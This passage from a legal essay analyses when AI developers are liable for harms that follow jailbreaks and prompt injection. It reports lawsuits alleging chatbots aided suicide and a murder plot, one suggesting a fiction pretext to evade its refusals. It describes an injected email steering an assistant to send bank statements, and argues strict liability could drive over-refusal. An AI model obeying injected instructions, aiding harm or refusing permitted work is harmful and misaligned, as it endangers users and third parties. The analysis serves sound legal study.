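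The court decided that the injured boy's guardian could sue anyway. Horton wrote that a company may be liable for an obvious danger, even one it has warned about, if it could have removed the danger without excessive cost or loss of efficiency. He allowed judges to stop such a case before it reaches a jury only if they find that the product's usefulness completely outweighs its risk or that the risk is negligible because it is so remote. By then, a federal rule already barred companies from making or importing new lighters that lack child resistance. The rule has been in effect since 1994, as a lawyer told the Texas Supreme Court in *Hernandez v. Tokai Corporation* (1999).

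A developer that relied on refusal training alone, when effective filters were cheap and well known, would be in much the same position as BIC. The comparison isn't perfect, because a child-resistant lighter that stops most toddlers will keep doing so, but people look for weaknesses in AI filters and post what they find online. A filter that stops most criminals this month may therefore not do so next month.

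The guardian had the right to sue, but in November 1998 a jury found that she had not proved that a BIC lighter started the fire. Investigators had found a BIC lighter in the hallway, near the fire, and six lighters of other makes in the main bedroom. The judge thought the verdict was clearly contrary to the evidence and ordered a new trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation* (1999). A victim of CyberCartel, whose agents ran on models from three companies, would have a similar problem identifying which company's model caused the harm, with less evidence available.

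### Easy, difficult and known jailbreaks

These precedents suggest that the effort a jailbreak takes should matter a great deal. Suppose a teenager copies a prompt from a public forum, pastes it into a chatbot and gets working ransomware. The risk is high because anyone can do the same, and the claimant can point to a filter that recognizes the prompt as an inexpensive alternative. The chatbot is like a package with the glued box but without the other two seals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an even easier case, in which a developer foresees a cyberattack and includes no safety features, and concludes that the developer could be negligent.

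If a team of experts needs three weeks to find a jailbreak, the claimant's position is much weaker. A McNeil official testified that the company's packaging could not stop "the Rembrandt kind of criminals", and Goettel did not think it had to. A better filter might have taken the experts five weeks to beat, but it would have prevented the harm only if they had given up first. People with that much skill may also need the model's help less. If a model could help kill very large numbers of people, though, even a small reduction in the probability of such an attack could justify an expensive safeguard.

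Publishing a difficult jailbreak makes it easy to use. A claimant may then argue that the developer knew about the problem and did not fix it. This argument fits awkwardly into product liability because, under the general rule as Gabison and Xian quote it, the product must have been defective "at the time of sale or distribution". BIC could not redesign a lighter it had already sold, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight. A court might therefore reasonably treat each day's service as a new distribution and consider what the company knew that day. If the court refuses, the claimant can still sue for negligence, which has no such cutoff.

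Either way, the developer needs some time to respond. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. Doing nothing for six months would be much harder to justify, but a developer might have a reason. If the jailbreak produces only what weaker models give to anyone who asks, fixing it could annoy many users while protecting almost nobody.

### Prompt injection

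The law looks quite different when the user is innocent, as when a woman's assistant reads an email containing invisible instructions and forwards her bank statements to a stranger. *Elsroth* is similar in that an outsider secretly interfered with something an innocent person then used, but it differs in two ways. The poisoner altered McNeil's capsules themselves, while the email's sender leaves the model unchanged and only sends it a message, which the assistant is designed to read. The capsules had also left McNeil's control before the tampering, whereas a model running on the developer's servers is still under the developer's control during the attack.

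The consumer expectations test is unhelpful to other victims, but it suits the woman's claim well. An ordinary user expects an assistant not to send her bank statements to strangers because a stranger asked it to. A warning could also make a difference. Goettel thought a warning about tampering would have been pointless because every over-the-counter medicine carried the same risk and buyers had no safer choice. The woman has a safer choice, since she could let the assistant read her mail without letting it send any.

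She can probably also meet the risk-utility test, because the assistant could have asked for her approval before sending a document to a new address. This would add a click for users, and it would work even when the model followed the hidden instructions. She therefore doesn't have to show that developers know how to make a model reliably ignore such instructions, which they don't. The design would be less attractive for an agent that sends thousands of messages a day, because people who have to approve every message soon stop reading them.

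It may be harder to decide whom to sue. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed in 2018 that companies build machine learning systems from a mix of free and commercial parts, which makes it difficult to establish which part failed. An email assistant might combine one company's model with another's software for reading mail and a third's for sending it. The researchers urged engineers to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an attack. The woman's loss may also be purely financial, in which case the economic loss rule could block her claim. The contract could block it too, because unlike most victims of a jailbreak, she has accepted the terms of service.

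Ball asks what should happen when a prompt injection that a user could not have foreseen leads the user's AI system to cause financial harm to a third party. The user has done nothing wrong, and the attacker may be impossible to find. If the developer can't be sued either, the third party bears the whole loss. A design claim against the developer would be stronger here than in an ordinary jailbreak case, because the developer couldn't say that the system had done what its user wanted.

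### Whether a harmful answer is a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a malfunction doctrine, which would let some claimants avoid much of this argument. It would allow a jury to infer carelessness when a model acts as a criminal would or violates a clear expectation of safety, though the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. He reasons that a developer whose model misbehaves badly has probably either failed to test for the problem or known about it and released the model anyway. He also favors the inference because many potential expert witnesses used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

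BIC's lawyer answered this kind of argument in *Carter* by telling the Texas court that nothing had gone wrong with the lighter, since it was made to produce a flame and had produced one. A developer could likewise say that its model answered a question, as intended. This reply is weaker for a model that has safeguards, because the developer intended it to refuse that question and the safeguard failed.

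Whether the model also behaved like a criminal depends on how the jailbreak worked. A chemist who helps a poisoner commits a crime if he does so knowingly, but may not if the poisoner cleverly deceived him. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by convincing a model that she wants to defend against one. He says the model may have been as careful as a reasonable person would have been. He would still hold the developer liable if, for example, the developer had failed to install reasonable monitoring that would have exposed her intentions, but that is ordinary negligence, which the claimant would have to prove. An agent that breaks into 50 companies on a flimsy pretext has more plausibly malfunctioned, since few people would accept the same excuse from a human hacker.

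The test of safety expectations covers more jailbreaks, because most people would say they expect a chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas. But the output alone is poor evidence that the developer was careless, since an easy attack and a difficult one could produce the same instructions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careless, and that a prompt from a public forum works on 90 percent of careless developers' models and 5 percent of careful ones'. If the prompt works, the odds are 18 to 1 that the developer was careless. Suppose also that an expert with three weeks can break all of the careless developers' models and 90 percent of the others. If the expert succeeds, the odds are only 10 to 9.

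A court that adopted the doctrine should therefore let the jury see how the user got the answer, as well as the answer. For a hosted model, the best record of that is the conversation, which the developer usually has. The claimant would have to obtain it before she could use a rule meant to spare her from investigating the developer.

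## When a user's wrongdoing relieves the developer

Even a developer with poor safeguards can argue that the person who got past them caused the harm. A criminal who jailbreaks a model deliberately defeats the developer's precaution, then deliberately commits the crime it was meant to prevent. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts and ordinary people usually stop looking for earlier causes once they reach a free, deliberate act aimed at the harm. If a thief cuts the padlock off a gun cabinet and shoots somebody, few people would say that the padlock's maker caused the death.

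Lawyers call a user's wrongful act a superseding cause when it relieves the developer of liability. This is probably a developer's strongest defense, because it would work even if the developer had been careless.

### Crimes the defendant should have guarded against

The main answer to this defense is Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law. Under this section, if a defendant was negligent because someone else was likely to act in a certain way, that person's act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", does not excuse the defendant. Otherwise, a duty to guard against crime would be worthless, because the crime itself would always be a complete defense.

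Courts apply the rule to landlords. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building whose owner had let security decline while crime was rising. A federal appeals court held that the attacker's guilt did not relieve the landlord of liability, because the purpose of security was to prevent such attacks.

Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010), conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of another person. Section 34 limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Both sections fit jailbreaks well because refusal training and filters exist to stop people from misusing a model. If a developer was careless about these safeguards, misuse is the risk that made its conduct careless.

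Section 34 also protects developers in some cases. Suppose a company carelessly releases a model without a filter for hacking requests, and a swindler uses the model to write love letters that trick a widower out of his money. The widower can't base his claim on the missing filter, because it raised the risk of hacking, not romance fraud. He would have to show that the company was careless about fraud.

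A larger gap in section 449 is that it applies only if the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime. A developer can therefore make much the same argument by saying that it owes strangers no duty to control its users, since people generally have no duty to stop others from committing crimes. The claimant's best reply is that the developer supplied a tool that made the crime easier, a situation section 19 covers. But judges can still refuse to recognize a duty for reasons of policy, as the South Carolina court did for the banks in *Huggins*.

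California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law matters most when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. It expressly lets companies argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still argue that a jailbreaker was at fault.

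### Guns and social media

Gun makers have a statutory superseding cause defense. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Act has an exception for defective designs, but it doesn't apply when someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act. The statute treats that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury.

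Developers sometimes compare themselves to gun makers, but the federal statute that shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their guns does not support the comparison well. Congress passed it because cities and victims were suing and the industry did not trust the courts to dismiss every case. AI developers have no such statute, and even gun makers can still be sued over their own conduct. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's highest court let families of victims of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting sue over a gun maker's advertising of its rifle, and the maker's insurers later settled for $73 million.

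Mexico tried to use another exception, for makers who knowingly break laws on selling guns. It claimed that American manufacturers were helping dealers who illegally supplied Mexican drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided those dealers. The manufacturers may have known that some dealers broke the law and done little about it, but aiding a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers' conduct was a proximate cause of the violence in Mexico, though it had agreed to consider that question.

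*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was similar. After a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law for aiding the group, which had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The Court reasoned that they had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and that failing to remove it did not amount to knowing and substantial assistance with the attack.

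Both decisions would defeat most claims that a developer aided a jailbreaker's crime. A user who tricks a model has usually hidden his purpose from the company as well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that English criminal law also requires an accessory to intend to help or encourage the crime, although very little encouragement is enough. In one case, the court said replying "oh goody" to a man who announces he will kill his wife could be sufficient. A chatbot can easily produce such a reply, but it legally has no guilty mind, and the company behind it usually knows nothing about the conversation.

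Negligence requires no such knowledge. The landlord in *Kline* did not know the intruder or want him to succeed, and the tenant still won. So neither Supreme Court decision directly blocks a claim that a developer took too little care. *Taamneh* still helps developers because the Court also doubted that communication companies generally have a duty to cut off customers who use their services illegally. A judge could extend that remark to chatbots, although a jailbroken model may write an attacker's software for him, whereas Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written.

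The suits against OpenAI have already blurred the distinction between aiding and negligence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the first eight California cases claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. The families' lawyers cite the state's law against aiding suicide, which covers only people who act deliberately. The families may therefore have to prove something close to intent, which an ordinary negligence claim would not require.

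### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The case that comes closest to testing whether a jailbreak excuses a developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes seven claims, among them strict product liability and negligence claims over both the chatbot's design and a failure to warn.

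The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Courthouse News quotes their statement that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user expressed. They also allege that OpenAI could have ended the conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege in the complaint that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to apply it to self-harm.

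OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the chatbot's warnings, which, if true, would mean he jailbroke it.

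OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the court the full transcripts of his chats under seal, and that the family had quoted from them selectively. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

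The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The two accounts are partly compatible. The New York Times had reported in August that the boy got past some refusals by saying he was writing a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. If that is right, he did bypass a safeguard, but using a method he got from ChatGPT. It would be strange for a company to escape liability because a user followed its product's suggestion.

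OpenAI's terms of use are a weak defense against this family, both as a contract and as evidence of misuse. Minors in California can cancel most contracts they make. Under the state's standard jury instruction, misuse excuses a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI plainly foresaw that some users would try to bypass its safeguards, because its terms forbid them to.

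OpenAI's better defense is probably that the chatbot did not cause the death. The parents have to show that their son would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. They can do so even if he was unwell before he used ChatGPT, because a death can have several causes. OpenAI can also rely on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. The court was worried about discouraging people from offering help, but nobody accused the counselors of helping the young man plan his death.

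No court has yet ruled on these arguments. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy made *Raine* one of the twelve coordinated California cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move, and the Raines had opposed it. The group has since grown, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that the lawyers expect to join it. In December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

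### Victims who were not the user

OpenAI's terms don't bind a stranger whom a ChatGPT user injures. The company can still cite the user's breach of its rules, but only as evidence that the user was mainly to blame. In *Raine*, the jury could reduce any award because of the boy's own conduct, but a stranger whom a user attacks has usually had no part in the misuse.

The killing of Suzanne Adams led to a suit of each type. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. His own estate is suing in federal court over his suicide, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause that case. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case over the mother's death would settle every question about the son's. Both complaints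 concern what the chatbot told a man who was already ill, not a jailbreak.

Soelberg's illness weakens OpenAI's defense. Hart and Honoré's principle applies to free and deliberate acts, and the estates will argue that his were neither. A professional criminal who jailbreaks a model to rob an insurer does act freely and deliberately, so a victory for Adams's estate would help the insurer less than it might seem to.

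In the other suits over violence, the argument is mostly about what OpenAI knew or should have done:

- *Florida State University.* A gunman who had used ChatGPT killed two people on the campus in April 2025. A survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers OpenAI's request to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That is a different defense from saying that he defeated its safeguards.
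- *Tumbler Ridge.* Families of people killed or injured at a school in British Columbia in February 2026 filed seven suits. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. OpenAI had closed the account months earlier, and later said that the attacker had opened another. She evaded a ban, which is a kind of bypass, but the families' main complaint is about OpenAI's silence.
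- *The North Carolina murder plot.* A 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for killing him, as Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports. The allegation is that the safeguards fell short, not that she overcame them.

OpenAI's claim that it had no duty to warn is stronger in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, but it can no longer claim ignorance if its own staff or systems have identified a user as a likely killer. A company that monitors its users carefully may therefore expose itself to more such claims than one that doesn't.

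*St. Clair v. xAI* shows that terms of use can sometimes affect a victim's claim. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of her into sexual images. Grok produced such images on request, without a jailbreak. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. She had accepted terms as a user, but her injury came from what other people did with the product. If courts enforced terms against people in her position, a victim's rights would depend on whether she had an account.

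State governments can largely avoid the argument over users' wrongdoing by suing over what the company said. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that the company falsely claimed its products were safe, and some complaints add that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. If OpenAI misled parents about how well those guardrails work, it did so before any teenager got around them, so the teenager's conduct does not excuse the deception.

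Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, after an investigation that grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) connects the suit to the campus shooting. In September the state asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order is meant to prevent future harm, so it depends less on who was to blame for one attack.

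None of these suits involves a competent criminal who jailbroke a model to harm a stranger. Courts could decide all of them without ruling on whether such a person's crime relieves the developer of responsibility.

### What the model added

Under Section 449, a user's crime does not automatically excuse the developer, but the claimant must still prove that better safeguards would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The developer will argue that the criminal could have found the same help in a search engine, a textbook or another company's model.

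Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers like the one in question succeed 10 percent of the time when a model refuses to help and they have to use other sources, and 15 percent of the time when it helps. Ten of every 15 successful attacks would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model's help made the difference is only one in three, and the victim loses. If the help instead raises the success rate from 4 percent to 10 percent, it made the difference in six of every ten successful attacks, and the victim wins. For the victim to win, the help roughly has to more than double the attacker's chances.

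If a model raises every criminal's success rate from 10 to 15 percent, it causes a third of the resulting crimes. Under this test, however, the developer would pay nothing for any of them, because no individual victim can prove that hers was among that third. Courts have sometimes relaxed the test, as in *Zuchowicz*, but they have no settled way of doing so for crimes.

Evidence about a particular attacker can be more informative than averages. If the conversation shows that he failed on his own for a week and succeeded an hour after the model corrected his code, a jury could reasonably conclude that the correction mattered. The developer would have a strong defense if the attacker had asked for facts available in any library. One conversation can include both kinds of help, so the claimant has to identify the answers that the safeguards should have blocked and show that those were the ones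 that helped the attacker.

She also has to prove which company's model the attacker used. This is much easier for victims who know the attacker. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge gave the company until 17 April, little more than a week after she sued, to hand his chat logs to her lawyers. Victims of an unknown hacker may not learn which company to ask until it has deleted the records.

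When several companies' models were involved, a victim might rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a single pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show who had fired it, so California's highest court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the pellet wasn't his. CyberCartel's victims could try the same argument against the three suppliers of its models. But the rule applies only if every defendant was careless, and one of the three may have had good safeguards. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to make gun makers share the cost of shootings according to their sales. One of its reasons was that guns and the ways companies market them vary, which is at least as true of models and their safeguards.

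### Dividing the damages

A court that finds both the criminal and the developer responsible has to divide the damages between them. The criminal is usually in prison, abroad or penniless, so the practical question is who pays his share.

Suppose a victim has $2 million in medical bills and lost earnings and $8 million in pain and suffering. The jury assigns 90 percent of the fault to the attacker and 10 percent to a careless developer, and the attacker has no money. The three main approaches give very different results:

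| Rule | Developer pays | Victim never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $1 million | $9 million |
| California's rule for negligence: full financial losses, plus a share of pain and suffering | $2.8 million | $7.2 million |
| The developer must cover the attacker's share too | $10 million | nothing |

The American Law Institute recommends the last rule for defendants who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong, even though it looks harsh on a company that was only a tenth to blame. Its reasoning is much like that of section 449. A jury will nearly always blame a gunman far more than the company that failed to stop him, so without the rule, a company that ignored its duty to guard against gunmen would pay very little in damages.

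Relieving a developer of liability can greatly reduce its spending on safety. In the invented example of an attack on a hospital and power station, a safeguard that cost the developer $4 million in computing prevented $15 million of expected harm each year. A developer that expected to pay for all of that harm would buy the safeguard. One that expected to pay for a tenth of it would leave the safeguard out, because spending $4 million would save it only $1.5 million in damages.

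States disagree about whether a careless defendant owes less when someone else caused the harm on purpose. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter*, a 1991 California case, a man shot outside a bar could collect only part of his pain-and-suffering damages from the bar because the jury had put 75 percent of the fault on the gunman. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman shot a man in a Walmart parking lot with poor security, Florida's highest court refused to let the store and its landlord reduce the damages they owed by blaming the gunman. Florida's legislature reversed that result in 2023, but only for suits against owners and operators of property. A victim of the Florida State shooting who proved that OpenAI was careless could argue that the older rule still applies to a chatbot.

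When a user harms himself, his own fault can reduce or eliminate what he recovers from the developer. California reduces his damages in proportion to his fault. Since 2023, Florida has barred recovery in most negligence suits when the claimant is more than half to blame, so a user in such a suit would recover nothing if the jury put most of the blame on him for bypassing the safeguards.

### Excusing the developer only for sophisticated jailbreaks

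Under one possible compromise, a jailbreak would break the causal chain only if it was sophisticated. The developer would remain responsible if a teenager pasted in a prompt from a public forum, but a team of experts who spent three weeks inventing a new method would be solely responsible. The rule seems fair to both sides and would give developers a reason to fix the easy jailbreaks first. It would also let a judge dismiss weak cases early, whereas a dispute about reasonable care often has to go to a jury.

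But it is hard to say whose sophistication should count. The hacker Trim needed skill to build an attack tool on jailbroken versions of Claude, but his customers may need none. If the court considers only the inventor's skill, the developer escapes responsibility for every later use of the jailbreak, even if it had months to block it. Yet a jailbreak that nobody could have anticipated would count as simple as soon as somebody sold it if the court looked only at the customer. A workable rule would have to depend on what the developer knew when the harm occurred and how long it had known.

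Also, the rule would change the result only when the developer was careless and reasonable care would have stopped even experts. A developer that took reasonable care isn't negligent and needs no further excuse. If the developer was careless but the experts would have beaten reasonable safeguards as well, the claim fails on factual cause.

Experts who spend three weeks on a jailbreak may send thousands of suspicious messages before one works. A company that monitored its accounts would have a good chance of noticing them, probably better than its chance of catching a teenager who pastes in one prompt. If the company ignored the warnings, the experts' skill is a poor reason to excuse it. Skill is also a poor reason to excuse a company whose model gives out the most dangerous biological information, because skilled and determined people are among those the safeguards are supposed to stop.

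The difficulty of a jailbreak still helps the developer as evidence on carelessness and factual cause, which the claimant has to prove anyway.

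## Negligence, strict liability and spending on robustness

A developer decides how much to spend on safeguards before anyone sues it, so liability prevents harm mainly through what the developer expects to pay. If it expected to pay for all the harm people do by jailbreaking its models, it would keep adding safeguards until another dollar of spending prevented less than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would owe damages for all of that harm. Under negligence, it owes damages only if it was careless, but the fear of being found careless can lead it to adopt the same safeguards. Ramakrishnan and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, disagree about how much the two rules differ in practice.

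### The Hand formula and industry custom

Judge Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. The owner was negligent if the burden of guarding the barge (B) was less than the probability that it would break away (P) times the loss if it did (L).

A developer can adopt more or fewer safeguards, so a court should compare the cost of each additional one with the additional harm it prevents. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2 percent if the developer does nothing, and three safety programs would reduce it by different amounts.

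| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,000 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. By Hand's test, a developer that stops at the advanced program is negligent. Strict liability would also lead the developer to buy the comprehensive program, as long as it could afford to pay for the catastrophe.

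Courts rarely have such figures, so they often look at what other companies do, but common practice doesn't settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case, also decided by Hand, about a tugboat that lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo, so Hand found the owner negligent. AI developers with weak filters therefore can't defend themselves just by showing that their competitors' filters are equally weak. However, Hand could blame the tug's owner because radios already existed, and it is much harder to blame a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented.

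### Precautions that courts overlook

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this weakness is serious because nobody yet knows how to make AI models reliably safe. He compares AI developers with the driver of an SUV who runs over a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects them to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether a company used well-established safety techniques, and not whether it should have built the model at all.

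Economists distinguish how carefully somebody drives from how much he drives, which they call his activity level. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that negligence controls activity levels poorly because a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents he still causes. Negligence also fails to encourage precautions that are hard to prove necessary in court. A construction company might keep an old crane because an injured person would struggle to show that it needed a newer one. If the company had to pay for every crane accident, it would buy the new crane whenever the crane cost less than the accidents it prevented.

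AI developers make many decisions that a jury would have trouble judging. A jury can easily understand a missing output filter, but it would struggle to decide whether a company should have hired 40 testers instead of 30. A developer's activity level includes how capable a model it releases and how many people can use the model without proving who they are.

Strict liability would also give developers a financial reason to research new safeguards, because they would pay damages for every successful jailbreak. Anthropic's 2026 filter was far cheaper to run than its predecessor, but no court would have found the company negligent for failing to invent it a year earlier. Anthropic developed the filter without the incentive of strict liability, so companies clearly have other motives, but these may be weaker at some companies than at others.

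Yet the legislation Weil has helped to write would not cover most jailbreaks. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would make a developer liable, without proof of carelessness, when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. This applies only if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Someone who jailbreaks an agent to rob an insurer intends the robbery, so the bill would not apply. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, introducing the interview *Liability for AI Harms*, notes that Weil treats deliberate misuse quite differently from a model that goes wrong by itself. The bill would be more useful to a user whose assistant acted against her wishes because of a prompt injection.

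Existing law on abnormally dangerous activities is a poor fit for jailbreaks. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity qualifies only if it remains highly dangerous when "all actors" take reasonable care, and a criminal who misuses a jailbroken model is not taking reasonable care. Courts have used much the same reasoning to keep gun sales out of the category.

The activity must also be uncommon. Shavell finds this requirement in no other country and traces it to the American Law Institute's advisers, who seem to have invented it in the 1930s. He would abolish it, since a dangerous activity does more harm when more people engage in it. Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become common soon, so developers will probably benefit from the requirement as long as it remains.

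In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity because developers say that their models can hack and that their guardrails are imperfect. His main example is OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved no criminal user. He admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, a requirement that would exclude most data theft.

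Legislators could override all these limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another of its model state bills, would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. The insurer's loss is far too small to qualify. The bill has no exception for harm that a criminal user intended, although victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

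### Carelessness in releasing a model

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The club won because the risk was tiny, but Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket there at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

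Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil's comparison with driving is misleading. People accept that others will drive for trivial reasons, so judges stop juries from second-guessing a trip to the shops, but people don't accept that a company may release a model with dangerous tendencies it can't control. AI developers defend themselves by saying that they took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which one had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

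This reply is convincing for the most dangerous models. A jury would surely listen to an argument that a company should not have released a weakly filtered model that could help design a pathogen. The reply is less convincing for a coding assistant that millions of people use and a few thousand use for crime. Such a product is unlike a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, and a court would probably look only for a missing safeguard, as Weil predicts.

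### Public benefits and over-refusal

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models do but receive only part of the benefit. If a model helps a doctor make a difficult diagnosis, the patient and her family benefit far more than the developer. The developer will therefore offer too little of a useful service. It may also avoid whole markets, and might, for instance, sell to businesses instead of the public because some members of the public are mentally ill and could come to harm.

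The same imbalance could cause over-refusal. A programmer might ask for code that scans a network for weaknesses. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to him and the people he protects, and earns the developer 1 cent. If one in a million people who ask will use the code in a crime that does $100,000 of damage, each answer causes 10 cents of expected harm. Answering is worthwhile for society, but under strict liability the developer would lose 9 cents on every answer and would do better to refuse. Under negligence it could answer without owing anything, because a reasonable company would also answer.

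In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell responds by proposing to combine strict liability with subsidies that reward the public benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees, and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. He regards letting developers escape the cost of their risks as a badly targeted subsidy. But a general grant would not solve the programmer's problem, because a developer that received $1 billion from the government would still save 9 cents by refusing him. The government would have to pay for each useful answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could identify which answers are useful.

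The developer could also check the programmer's identity, or build a filter that distinguishes his request from a thief's. Strict liability would give it a reason to do both. Over-refusal has causes other than fear of lawsuits, since Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 when no court had held a developer liable for misuse. A negligence rule can cause over-refusal too, because juries make mistakes and even a successful defense costs money. Ramakrishnan concedes this but points out that judges can dismiss weak negligence claims early by ruling that the developer had no duty.

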